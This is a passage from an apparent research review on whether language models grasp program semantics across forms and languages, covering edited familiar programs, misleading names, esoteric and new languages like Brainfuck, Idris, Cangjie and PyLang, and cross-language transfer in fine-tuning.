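Marinov and colleagues conclude that models rely on associations from pretraining instead of applying the rules they are given. The results for division by zero support this conclusion. The losses with new symbols support it less strongly, because a model may simply fail to look up each symbol correctly.

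### Small edits to well-known programs

A model can also rely on habit in ordinary Python, by recognising a program and recalling what such programs usually return. This possibility hardly mattered in 2021, when Austin, Odena and colleagues at Google reported in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* that even their best models, with up to 137 billion parameters, generally could not predict a program's output for a given input.

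By 2025, models could do this well enough for researchers to study how. In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) compared two sets of short list-processing programs: 112 common functions, such as sorting and searching, written by GPT-4o, and 100 programs sampled at random from a grammar, which are unlikely to resemble anything in the training data.

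They then made one small edit to each program, such as changing `+` to `-`, `and` to `or`, or 1 to 0. They kept an edit only if the new program ran without errors and gave a different output. Suppose a function finds the largest number in a list, and the edit changes `>` to `<` so that it finds the smallest. For the list 4, 7, 2, the right answer changes from 7 to 2. If a model still answers 7, it has given the original program's output, which the researchers call *reversion*. Reversion is more informative than an ordinary error because a calculation mistake would rarely produce exactly that answer.

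The table shows percentages. The reversion figures exclude programs that return only true or false.

| Model | Common functions: original | Edited | Reversion on edited | Random programs: original | Edited | Reversion on edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91.7 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 45.8 | 45.5 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99.6 | 73.4 | 26.1 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 0.8 |
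| GPT-4o | 100 | 80.1 | 16.0 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 0.2 |
| QwQ 32B | 100 | 95.7 | 3.0 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 0.1 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 99.9 | 0 | 98.7 | 98.5 | 0 |

The random programs serve as a control. Editing them made almost no difference to performance, so edited programs are not harder in themselves. The older models did worse on edited versions of the common functions because they mistook them for the originals. The reasoning models at the bottom of the table rarely made this mistake.

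The reasoning models still responded to familiarity. When Yang and colleagues showed each model both versions and told it to choose the one it was more confident about, o3-mini chose the original for 97% of the common functions but for only about half of the random programs. It answered correctly whichever version it chose.

The researchers also tested the models on solutions to contest problems published after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o was right on 89.4% of the originals and 79.6% of the edited versions. The drop suggests that new problems still contain familiar patterns.

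PLSemanticsBench also tested some of the models. o3-mini was almost perfect when a `+` in the program became a `-`, but lost 37 points on short programs when the rules gave `+` the meaning of `-`. It can therefore work through a program it has not seen before, rather than just recall outputs, but has difficulty giving a familiar sign a new meaning. This fits neither the surface-form view, which predicts trouble with unfamiliar programs, nor a strong version of the shared-concept view, which predicts small losses once the prompt states the new rule.

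These models work through the program line by line in their reasoning text, so their success does not show that they represent the whole computation internally.

Real code is much harder for language models. In *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025) split 500 problems into a simpler and a more complex half by measures such as nesting and calls to other code. Gemini 3 Pro predicted the output correctly for 78.4% of the simpler problems and 44.4% of the complex ones, all of which came from real projects. The outputs can be objects with many parts, and one wrong part makes the answer wrong, so a low score could reflect the amount of detail to track as much as a poor grasp of the code.

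A model that understands how a program executes should be able to predict its output and to change an input so that the program takes a different path. *The Path Not Taken* (2026) tests both skills on the same programs and finds that many models succeed at only one. This suggests that output prediction alone is not an adequate measure of understanding.

### New names for the same behaviour

Renaming variables and functions is the only change of form here with a human comparison. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reused an earlier experiment in which 50 computer science students predicted the output of short Python and JavaScript functions. Some versions had meaningless names, and others had misleading ones, like the name `compute_max` that *When Names Disappear* (2025) gives to a function that computes a sum. The table shows the percentage of correct answers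 for the students and the two strongest models.

| | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |

Meaningless names hardly affected either model, but misleading names lowered each model's score by 11 or 12 points. Similarly, operators with a conflicting meaning usually hurt performance more than unfamiliar symbols did. Misleading names lowered the students' scores by only two or three points, so these models were more easily misled by names than the students were.

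The models in this comparison are small and date from 2025. Le and colleagues ran them with 21 kinds of prompt, some deliberately unhelpful, such as a limit of 50 tokens, so the overall levels for students and models are not comparable. The changes within each row are more trustworthy. The most experienced students did better with misleading names (56%) than with the originals (40%), but the groups were small and this could be chance. People may not cope as well with swapped operators, because programmers expect variable names to vary in quality but have almost never seen a plus sign that subtracts.

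More capable models can be misled by names too. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) is a case study in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made deliberately obscured code readable again. The model kept names that were wrong but plausible. But a program with a badly named function can still compute the right thing, so this does not show that the model misunderstood what the code does.

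### Recognising two programs as equivalent

The most direct test of whether a model can recognize what a program does regardless of its form is to show it two programs and ask whether they always behave the same. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) reports that simple changes to code undermine the performance of models such as GPT-4o. Later models have done far better on a similar test.

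Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026), in *SCRBench*, applied one to five automatic edits to short Python programs. Some edits preserve the behaviour, such as turning `a > b` into `b < a`, renaming a variable or rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop. Others change it, such as turning `a > b` into `a < b`. They asked five models to judge whether the programs in each of 4,500 pairs were equivalent, as half of the pairs were. Qwen3-235B judged 99.7% of the pairs correctly, and its accuracy did not fall as the number of edits grew. GPT-4.1-nano scored 55.5%, mostly because it called nearly every pair different and recognised only 11.6% of the equivalent ones.

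A model can give the correct verdict without finding the reason for it. Mistral-Small-24B scored 94.7% on equivalence, but when the behaviour had changed, it identified the edit responsible only 54.4% of the time. The best models were almost perfect at identifying the edit too, with GPT-OSS-120B reaching 97.1%. They seem to need written reasoning to do this, since Qwen3-235B scored 43.5% when it answered directly and 93.5% when it reasoned step by step.

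The hardest task was to list every edit in a valid order. GPT-OSS-120B had the best score, 39.3%, and no model scored above about 1% on cases with five edits. Saghatchian and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on equivalence overstates how well models reason about the effects of changes. This is fair for Mistral-Small, but less convincing for the strongest models. At most one edit in each pair affects what the program does, so most of the listed edits are harmless, such as an unused assignment. Missing one of those makes the answer wrong, even if the model has identified how the program's behaviour changed.

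## Programming languages the models have rarely seen

Many of the failures with swapped operators occur because models follow patterns learned in training. When a language has very little training data, fewer of these patterns interfere, but the model also has fewer examples to imitate. It has to rely on a description of the language and the results of running its programs.

### Eighty problems in five esoteric languages

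*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The models had to solve each problem in five esoteric languages, which people invented as puzzles or jokes. The prompt contained a guide to the language with a few short examples, and a program had to pass all six tests to count as correct.

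In Python, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems. In the esoteric languages, the best score was 11.2%, or nine problems, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 with feedback on how its earlier attempts had failed. No model solved any problem in these languages beyond the 20 easiest.

The table shows the best score in each language across all models and prompts. The last column shows how many of the programs GPT-5.4 wrote without solved examples or feedback were unparseable, meaning they failed before running.

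| Language | What programs consist of | Tagged GitHub repositories | Best score | Unparseable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands | 2,028 | 6.2% | 15–20% |
| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% | All |
| Befunge-98 | A grid of characters, read in four directions | 86 | 11.2% | 15–20% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to functions, without variables | 25 | 1.2% | Nearly all |
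| Shakespeare | The dialogue of a play | 11 | 2.5% | 70% or more |

Adding three solved examples to the prompt hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 points, but their detailed scores work out to a gain of only 0.25 points, from 26 to 31 correct programs in 2,000 attempts. They list the examples in an appendix as three of the benchmark's own problems, but state elsewhere that the examples revealed no solutions. If the appendix is right, a model could have scored 3.8% in every language by copying the examples, yet most scores were lower. The low scores would then suggest a fault in the test more than a limit on what models can learn from examples.

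Examples have helped models in languages closer to familiar ones. Wang, Amjith and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, gave models example solutions that another model had written and people had checked. Accuracy rose from 17% to 31% in Pyth and from 51% to 65% in Minipy, both derived from Python. This fits a conference abstract for *EsoLang-Bench*, which concludes that examples mainly activate what a model learned in training.

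### From wrong logic to unparseable code

A Brainfuck program works on a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The commands `>` and `<` move to the next or previous cell, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, `,` reads a character and `.` prints one. Commands in square brackets repeat until the current cell is zero. Sharma and Chopra give this as a model's first attempt at adding two numbers:

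```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

For the input `5 7`, it does the following:

1. The first `,` reads the character 5 and stores its character code, 53.
2. `>` moves to the second cell, and `,` reads the next character, which is the space. Its code is 32.
3. The loop adds one to the first cell and subtracts one from the second until the second is zero. The first cell now holds 85.
4. `<.` moves back and prints the character with code 85, the letter U. (The appendix lists a different wrong output.)

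The program is valid, but it adds character codes, including the code for the space. A correct program has to recognise spaces and minus signs, combine digits into numbers and turn the result back into digits, and Brainfuck has no commands for any of these steps.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, 35% to 60% of GPT-5.4's failures were programs that ran but gave wrong answers. In the other three languages, most programs did not parse. Sharma and Chopra conclude that models cannot learn the syntax of the rarest languages from a guide, and that in somewhat less rare languages, models get the syntax right but mistranslate the algorithm.

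Rarity only partly explains why models write programs that don't parse. Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace, yet models write far fewer unparseable programs in it. The languages also differ in how strict they are. In Brainfuck, only unbalanced brackets make a program invalid, since interpreters ignore every character that is not a command. A Shakespeare program has to bring characters on stage before they speak.

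The 0% result in Whitespace also depends on the test's interpreter, which rejected programs with visible characters, although Sharma and Chopra describe these characters as having no effect in the language. Models often added some, such as an introductory line in English. These programs might still have failed in an interpreter that ignored visible characters, because the spaces in an English sentence would count as commands.

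### Agents that generate their programs

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested six coding agents on the same problems, but left out Unlambda because the language's interpreter was slow. For each language, an agent worked through all 80 problems in one session and kept its files between problems. It could run programs any number of times and submit up to three solutions per problem, but it could not see the inputs or expected outputs of the hidden tests.

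The table shows the percentage of problems each agent solved.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
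| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

When the researchers repeated the sessions, no result changed by more than two problems out of 80. The same six agents score within seven points of each other on the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, so a good score there is weak evidence of how well an agent will handle an unfamiliar language.

The best agents rarely wrote Brainfuck or Befunge-98 themselves. For the problem of adding two numbers, Opus first wrote a Brainfuck program of 1,884 characters by hand, and it failed. Opus then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code. The generated program was 24,500 characters long and passed every test. A much simplified piece of such a generator might look like this:

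```python
def add_into(source, target):
    return go(source) + "[-" + go(target) + "+" + go(source) + "]"
```

Here `go` keeps track of the current cell and returns the `>` or `<` commands needed to reach another one. Starting from cell 0, `add_into(1, 0)` produces `>[-<+>]`, which adds cell 1 to cell 0. Opus wrote similar functions for copying cells, comparing values and storing numbers as decimal digits, and reused them in later problems.

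To test how much this mattered, the researchers forbade the two best agents to generate code. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus from 64 to 27. Scores in Befunge-98 also dropped sharply, but those in Whitespace and Shakespeare hardly changed. They enforced the ban by removing the agents' access to the command line, so some of the drop may come from losing other tools, such as scripts for checking a program.

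The method also worked with languages other than Python. With generators in JavaScript, GPT-5.4 solved 77 Brainfuck problems and Opus solved 63. With generators in Rust, they solved 79 and 55, respectively.

The researchers also tried to pass the method on to three weaker agents. One version of the prompt gave only written advice, such as treating Python as a compiler and storing numbers as decimal digits. Another added a small library of helper code, taken mostly from Opus's sessions, that contained no solutions to the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

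| Agent | Brainfuck: no help | Advice | Advice and library | Befunge-98: no help | Advice | Advice and library |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini lacked working code more than they lacked the idea behind it. The Brainfuck results support this, since the library contained the decimal arithmetic that many of the problems need. The Befunge-98 results are harder to explain, because that library contained only a simulator, and the agents could already run Befunge-98 programs as often as they liked.

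Haiku could not make use of the library, and it did not benefit from more test runs. When the researchers removed the limit of three runs per problem, Opus improved in both languages while Haiku stayed near the bottom.

### Why the two sets of scores are not comparable

GPT-5.4 solved five Brainfuck problems in the first study and 79 in the second, with the same reasoning setting. The agent still solved 29 when it had to write Brainfuck directly, so generated code accounts for much of the difference but not all of it.

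In *EsoLang-Bench*, the model handled each problem separately, could revise a program at most five times, and had to fit each complete program into one response of up to 32,000 tokens. An agent could build a program in a file over many turns and keep whatever it learned from earlier problems. These files are a form of the external memory that agents have in Qiao and colleagues' theory.

The guides differed too. The agents' guide to Brainfuck includes ready-made patterns, such as one for copying a cell, and a warning that numbers arrive as characters. Overlooking this was the mistake in the short program above. But the first study was easier in one respect, because a model revising a program could see the inputs and expected outputs of the tests that decided its score.

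The averages also cover different languages, because the agents did not have to write Unlambda. Scores changed most on Whitespace, where every model scored 0% in the first study, while Haiku, one of the weaker agents in the second, solved 81% of the problems. A change this large reflects the difference between the two set-ups more than the models' grasp of algorithms.

### Whether the detour through Python shows understanding

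A generator works only if its author knows exactly what each Brainfuck command does. The function `add_into` is correct because its loop leaves one cell at zero and the pointer at a known position. The agents' algorithms also stayed much the same whichever language they used for the generator. In Python, JavaScript and Rust, GPT-5.4's plan was to read two signed numbers, combine them and print the digits.

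Opus also adapted algorithms to Brainfuck. Programmers often check whether one string is a rotation of another by searching for it in two copies of the other joined together. Opus judged that a search would be hard to build and decided to try every rotation instead. Human programmers rely on compilers for similar reasons, and few people would take this as a sign that they do not understand computation. On this reading, building a generator is a general programming skill, which the agents applied to languages they had rarely seen.

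On the sceptical reading, the generator lets an agent keep programming in Python. The agent has to understand only fragments of Brainfuck a few characters long, which Python assembles into an algorithm. A model whose abstractions work only in familiar languages could succeed the same way. When GPT-5.4 had to write Brainfuck directly, it failed on 51 problems that it can solve in Python.

The ban's results cannot settle which reading is right, because the ban also forced the agents to write very long programs without a mistake. Whitespace and Shakespeare are both rarer than Brainfuck, yet the ban hardly affected results in them. The researchers note that programs in these two languages are often short or structured enough to write directly. The length and fragility of Brainfuck programs therefore probably explain more of the loss than unfamiliarity does. Researchers could check this by comparing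 the ban's effect on problems with short and long Brainfuck solutions.

The results are good evidence that the strongest agents can work out and use the rules of a rare language. But an agent that uses a program to generate Brainfuck code never has to write the whole algorithm in Brainfuck itself, so the results are weak evidence about whether one internal state represents an algorithm in both Python and Brainfuck.

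### The objection that these languages are hard for everyone

People find Brainfuck difficult too, so a low score may reflect an awkward language more than a narrow model. Sharma and Chopra respond that one of them solved most of the problems in all five languages using only the guides and the interpreters. But they did not test other programmers, and the sample solutions in the paper are all very simple. One solution, written in Shakespeare, contains the line "You are 72", which the agents' guide gives as an example of invalid code.

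They also argue that AI systems have succeeded at olympiad mathematics, so difficulty alone should not push scores close to zero. This argument is not strong, because proving a hard theorem is very different from keeping track of thousands of Brainfuck commands. The agent study provides better evidence that the problems are not simply too hard. GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems, so they are clearly solvable with suitable tools.

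That still does not separate the effect of a language being unfamiliar from the effect of it being awkward to use. Long Brainfuck programs would be hard to write by hand even if models had as much training data for Brainfuck as for Python. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that isolating the effect of scarce data would take a controlled experiment, such as one with an invented language.

The scores also come from models dating from early 2026 or before. Sharma and Chopra planned to start retesting models on 1 November 2026, with at least 40 new private problems. Newer agents have almost no room to improve on GPT-5.4's results on the current problems, so measuring much progress would require new problems or a ban on generators.

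### Learning Idris from a compiler

Rare languages made for practical use avoid much of the awkwardness. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested GPT-5 on Idris, a functional language similar to Haskell. Idris types can express facts such as the length of a list, and the compiler rejects programs that contradict them. GitHub has about 2,300 Idris repositories, compared with 24 million for Python.

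GPT-5 solved 22 of 56 exercises (39%) at the first attempt. On the exercises available in both languages, it solved 45 of 50 in Python. The researchers then tried several kinds of help, each starting from the same first attempts:

| Help | Exercises solved, out of 56 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22 |
| Failed tests from the exercise website, up to five rounds | 27 |
| A guide to common errors, written by GPT-5 | 30 |
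| The Idris reference manual | 34 |
| Compiler errors and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 |

GPT-5 reached 96% when shown compiler errors. The errors were mostly superficial. In the first round of testing, the compiler reported 123 undefined names and 111 ambiguous ones, but only 11 type mismatches. On the harder exercises, GPT-5 usually needed many corrections before its program compiled, then few or none to pass the tests. The algorithms were mostly right, as the expression-gap view predicts.

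The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the compiler's messages, because this method also allowed four times as many attempts as the website's tests did. A run with 20 attempts and no messages would have helped separate the effect of the messages from that of the extra attempts. The researchers also warn that GPT-5 may have seen solutions to these public exercises in training.

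The study shows that clear feedback can make up for many gaps in GPT-5's knowledge of Idris. Krishnamachari has described the result more boldly, in a remark that ITPro used as a headline: "AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training". But GPT-5's weights did not change, so it would not carry what it had learned into the next session. It had also begun with some knowledge of Idris and presumably much more of Haskell.

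### Learning Cangjie from its documentation

Cangjie, a general-purpose language from Huawei, is a stronger test because it only appeared in June 2024. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, built an agent that can browse and search the official documentation, look up types and run code, with up to 15 turns per problem. The table shows the percentage solved in one of their tests, which used 155 HumanEval problems adapted to Cangjie.

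| Model | No help | One search of the documentation | Up to five searches | Agent | Agent's programs that compiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 40 | 47 | 63 | 71 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8 | 46 | 53 | 74 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 59 | 66 | 82 | 86 |

Qwen3-Max's score fell from 74% to 54% when the agent could not run or submit code for feedback. It also fell to 54% when the agent could browse the documentation but not search it by meaning.

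About nine in ten of the agents' programs that compiled were also correct, so most failures came from invalid Cangjie code. As with Idris, this fits the expression-gap view. But as with PyLang, the models may have translated memorized Python solutions, which is especially likely here because HumanEval is so well known.

Seeing correct Cangjie code also helped. Without tools, DeepSeek and Qwen failed every translation from Java to Cangjie, but they repaired 56% and 63% of faulty Cangjie programs, respectively. Each faulty program already contained most of the syntax and had only one bug, so the model had little to write.

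Shen and colleagues also compared the agents with two models fine-tuned on Cangjie. One solved 35% of the HumanEval problems, while the agent using Claude solved 82%. The other translated 61% of the Java programs correctly, while the agent using Claude translated 76%. They conclude that using documentation and feedback works better than fine-tuning for such a new language. But the comparison is uneven because the fine-tuned models had only about 7 billion parameters and could not look anything up or test their programs.

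## What further training on code carries over

A model fine-tuned on Cangjie may write correct programs partly because its pretraining data included Cangjie code. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues removed this uncertainty by using a language they invented, PyLang.

### Learning an invented language

The researchers collected 2,250 contest problems with correct solutions in both PyLang and Python. They fine-tuned two copies of each of three Qwen 3 models, one on the PyLang solutions and the other on the Python solutions. They then tested both copies on 352 other problems, 251 from CodeForces and 101 from MBPP. The table shows the percentage solved.

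| Model | PyLang, before | PyLang, after | Python, before | Python, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0 | 36.1 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0 | 38.6 | 52.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.4 | 47.2 | 54.0 | 63.6 |

In the largest model, fine-tuning cut the share of PyLang programs that failed to parse from 77% to 2.5%, but PyLang was still 16 points behind Python. The gap did not narrow consistently with model size; it was 12 points for the smallest model and 19 for the middle one.

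Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no training on PyLang. Its prompt contained the interpreter's source code, ready-made code for reading input, and a warning about an unsupported way of indexing arrays. The model solved 58.0% of the problems in PyLang and 87.5% in Python. GPT-5.4 solved 51.1% in PyLang and 78.7% in Python.

To find out whether the models chose the right algorithm, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether two programs for the same problem used the same algorithm. Sonnet 4.5's PyLang and Python programs matched in 79% of pairs, and its Java and Python programs matched in 80%, so writing in PyLang hardly affected its choice of algorithm. It solved 112 problems only in Python, and for 75% of them its failed PyLang program used the same algorithm as its Python program.

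The conclusion that models know the algorithm but cannot express it fits Sonnet much better than it fits the models fine-tuned on PyLang. The two copies of Qwen 32B used the same algorithm for 51% of the problems, and the two copies of Qwen 8B for only 38%. Where Qwen 8B succeeded in Python but failed in PyLang, the algorithms differed in 58% of cases and matched in 27%, and the judge could not classify the rest. When both copies solved a problem, however, they used the same algorithm 73% to 86% of the time, depending on the model's size. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned model tends to switch to another approach when the right one is hard to write in PyLang.

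### What nearly identical activations can hide

The researchers also compared the activations of the two copies of Qwen 8B, using 60 test problems. Their measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which shows whether two models' activations group texts in the same way. Its usual, linear form is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Each row of X holds one model's activations for a text, and the same row of Y holds the other model's, with each model's average subtracted. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets of activations differ at most in rotation and overall size.

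At the six layers the researchers report, the two copies had a CKA of 0.968 to 1.000 with each other. At the last of these layers, their CKA with the original model was only 0.63 and 0.66, so fine-tuning had changed both a great deal and in much the same way. The researchers conclude that the copies solve problems similarly inside and differ only when they produce the code.

CKA gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose that 90% of the variation lies along a direction common to both models, and the remaining 10% lies along a direction in each model unrelated to anything in the other. CKA is then 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 0.988. If the choice of the next token depended on that 10%, the two models could still write completely different programs.

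The results for Qwen 8B suggest that something like this happened. Its two copies had nearly identical activations as measured by CKA, yet they used different algorithms for most problems, so the high CKA cannot mean that they had settled on the same algorithm. The copies also started from the same weights and trained on the same problems in the same format, which would make them similar in many ways unrelated to algorithms.

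The comparison is also between two models, but a shared abstraction would have to appear within one model working in two languages. A more direct test would compute an edit from Python prompts and check whether it changes the function that the PyLang copy writes. Christensen and colleagues did this with familiar languages.

### Whether the missing library explains the gap

PyLang has no built-in way to split a string, sort a list or convert text to a number. A typical PyLang program takes about 35 lines to read one number, which Python does with `n = int(input())`. The researchers report that PyLang solutions are three to five times as long as Python ones, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

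To estimate roughly how much length could matter, suppose that every failure came from a random slip, equally likely on every line in both languages. If Sonnet 4.5 gets 87.5% of its Python programs right, it should get 67% (0.875³) of programs three times as long right, and 51% of programs five times as long. Its actual score in PyLang, 58%, is within this range. For Qwen 32B, the same calculation predicts 10% to 26%, far below its actual 47%. Many of Qwen's failures in Python must have had other causes, such as a wrong algorithm, which do not become more likely as programs get longer. The calculation is too crude to prove anything, but length alone could account for Sonnet's lower score in PyLang.

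Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues considered this objection and sorted the problems by how much the Python solution relied on built-in functions. The table shows how many points lower each model scored in PyLang.

| Reliance on built-in functions | Problems | Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 32B | Qwen 8B | Qwen 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 238 | 28 | 13 | 17 | 12 |
| Medium | 83 | 35 | 19 | 16 | 1 |
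| High | 31 | 26 | 36 | 39 | 39 |

The Qwen models clearly did worse without the library on the problems where they most needed it. The researchers argue that the gap in the first row is a purer measure of what the models cannot express, because the two languages offer much the same tools for those problems. But MBPP contributed only 101 problems in all, so at least 137 of the 238 came from CodeForces. According to the paper's appendix, every PyLang solution to a CodeForces problem has to start by splitting the input into lines and converting the digits by hand.

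The best control would be to have the models write Python using only what PyLang offers, such as `while` loops and `len()`. The researchers report no such test. If Sonnet's Python score fell to about 58% under these restrictions, the missing library would explain the gap between its Python and PyLang scores. If the score stayed near 87.5%, the unfamiliar language would explain it. Without this control, the gap is best read as an upper limit on how much unfamiliarity lowers the score.

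Changes to Sonnet's prompt also point to specific obstacles. With only the interpreter's source code, Sonnet solved 16.5% of the problems. Adding code for reading input raised this to 40.3%, and adding only the warning that `arr[i][j]` indexing does not work raised it to 37.4%. Removing two obstacles more than tripled Sonnet's score, so it evidently did not lack a general ability to write PyLang.

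### A new function in familiar languages

In Christensen and colleagues' experiment with "vantril" and other invented names, the models already knew the languages, and only the function was new.

For each of four functions, the researchers combined three wordings of the request with three Python implementations to make nine training examples. They trained all of the model's weights on these examples for 36 passes, at three learning rates. They then asked the model for the function in nine other languages.

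The more capable models learned to write each of the four functions in more than one language. The researchers show the scores only in charts and describe the transfer in these general terms, so it was probably far from complete. They expect more careful training to improve it. Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code, served as a control. It learned the functions in Python but could not write them in any other language, including those it knew, so fine-tuning on code does not automatically produce transfer.

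Vantril is only a new name for a familiar computation. Kanex is slightly harder, because models have seen few programs that add one to each digit before summing, although the result is just the digit sum plus the number of digits. The experiment is good evidence that a model can link a new name to a computation in a form that several languages share. It is weaker evidence about whether a model can learn a truly new algorithm in one language and use it in another, because all four functions combine steps that are very common in code.

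The results for PyLang and vantril are compatible. A model needs little training to connect a new name like vantril to known operations when it can already write those operations in every language. To learn PyLang, the model has to relearn how to write each operation, and if it gets one wrong, every program that uses that operation will be wrong too.

### Practice in one language and tests in another

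If models use the same process to find algorithms in every programming language, practice at solving problems in Python should also make them better at solving problems in Go. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Parallel-SFT* (2026) with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the model with reinforcement learning on 6,617 CodeForces problems, rewarding it when its program passed the tests. They ran the training separately in each of 11 languages and measured the results in Go, PHP and Ruby.

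Training in the target language steadily improved the pass rate, but training in other languages helped little on average and sometimes made the model worse. The problems were the same in every language, so any improvement in the model's choice of algorithms should have carried over. The weak transfer is evidence against a strong version of the shared-concept view, at least for this model. However, the training may have mainly improved how the model handled the details of each language, such as reading input in Go, and barely changed its choice of algorithms.

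Earlier evidence on transfer between programming languages is mixed. According to Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, a 2025 study of up to 41 languages by Baltaji and colleagues found that transfer from another language clearly beat having no training examples, and that it worked best between similar languages. Wu and colleagues cite the same study as finding that putting examples from another language in the prompt often made code generation worse than giving no examples. Both accounts could be right if recognising what a program does transfers more easily than writing one. Wu and colleagues associate the positive results with tasks such as code search, where the model does not have to write a program.

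Wu and colleagues then tried to make practice transfer better by changing the fine-tuning that came before it. They took 3,111 problems with Python solutions, had a larger model translate the solutions into other languages, and kept only translations that passed the tests. From these they made three training sets, each with about 142,000 programs covering all the problems:

- programs in one language only
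- programs in eight languages, with every problem solved in all eight
- programs in eight languages, with every problem solved in only one

The researchers fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on each set, applied reinforcement learning in Python or C++, and tested it in Go, PHP and Ruby. The sets excluded those three languages, but the researchers also trained a comparison model on the target language throughout.

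The training set with every problem in all eight languages gave the best transfer. Having eight languages without matching solutions also helped in some cases, but less. When the models practised in Python and were tested in languages from the other seven in the training set, matching solutions even led to better results than training on the target language alone. The same pattern appeared in a second task, judging whether someone else's program was correct. The models were weak at contest problems, though, and solved only about 12% even when they both practised and were tested in Python.

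Training on matching solutions also made the models' activations more alike for equivalent programs. Wu and colleagues took 312 new programs and compared the activations for their translations into Go, PHP and Ruby. To avoid the misleadingly high similarity that Diera and colleagues found, they subtracted the similarity of programs that solve different problems. Matching solutions increased the adjusted similarity most in the middle layers, where other studies had found representations of meaning. This fits the idea that practice transfers through a shared representation, which the researchers present as a hypothesis because they did not edit the activations to see whether transfer depended on them. The translations followed the style of the original code closely, so some of the similarity could come from details such as comments.

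The researchers also suggest why models might share less between programming languages than between human ones. A small fraction of pretraining texts contain a sentence along with its translation, which can add up to tens of millions of pairs, and people write about similar subjects in every language. A code file almost never contains the same program in two languages, and programmers use different languages for different jobs, so a Python script for training a neural network seldom has a counterpart in Ruby. If this is right, pretraining does less to make a model connect the languages than Christensen and colleagues' artificial data did, where every function occurred in every language.

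Their results still conflict somewhat with the successful edits to Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. Those models are newer and larger than Llama-3.1-8B, and the edits involved simple functions on digits, not contest problems. The findings may also be compatible, because a model can represent a digit sum in a way that Python and Go share, while the weight changes that improve its Python programs mostly affect other parts of the model.

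### Learning Fortran from test results

Practice in the target language can have large effects even when the model initially scores close to zero. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models in five less common programming languages. Their method checks only what a program prints for a given input, so the same tests work in any language. The model receives no solutions to imitate. It writes 32 programs for each of 5,369 contest problems and gets a reward for each one that passes.

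The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen 3 4B solved on a version of LiveCodeBench that the researchers adapted for many languages.

| | Lua | Julia | R | OCaml | Fortran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 11 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| After training in that language | 23 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 |

In Fortran, the untrained model wrote only 158 correct programs in about 172,000 attempts at the training problems, even with a page of advice on common mistakes in its prompt. These few successes were enough for training to start improving the model. During training, it wrote about 11,400 correct programs in the same number of attempts, and it kept its improvement in the final test without the advice. Fine-tuning the model instead on 1,987 Fortran programs by Claude Sonnet 4 worked much less well, bringing it to only 3%.

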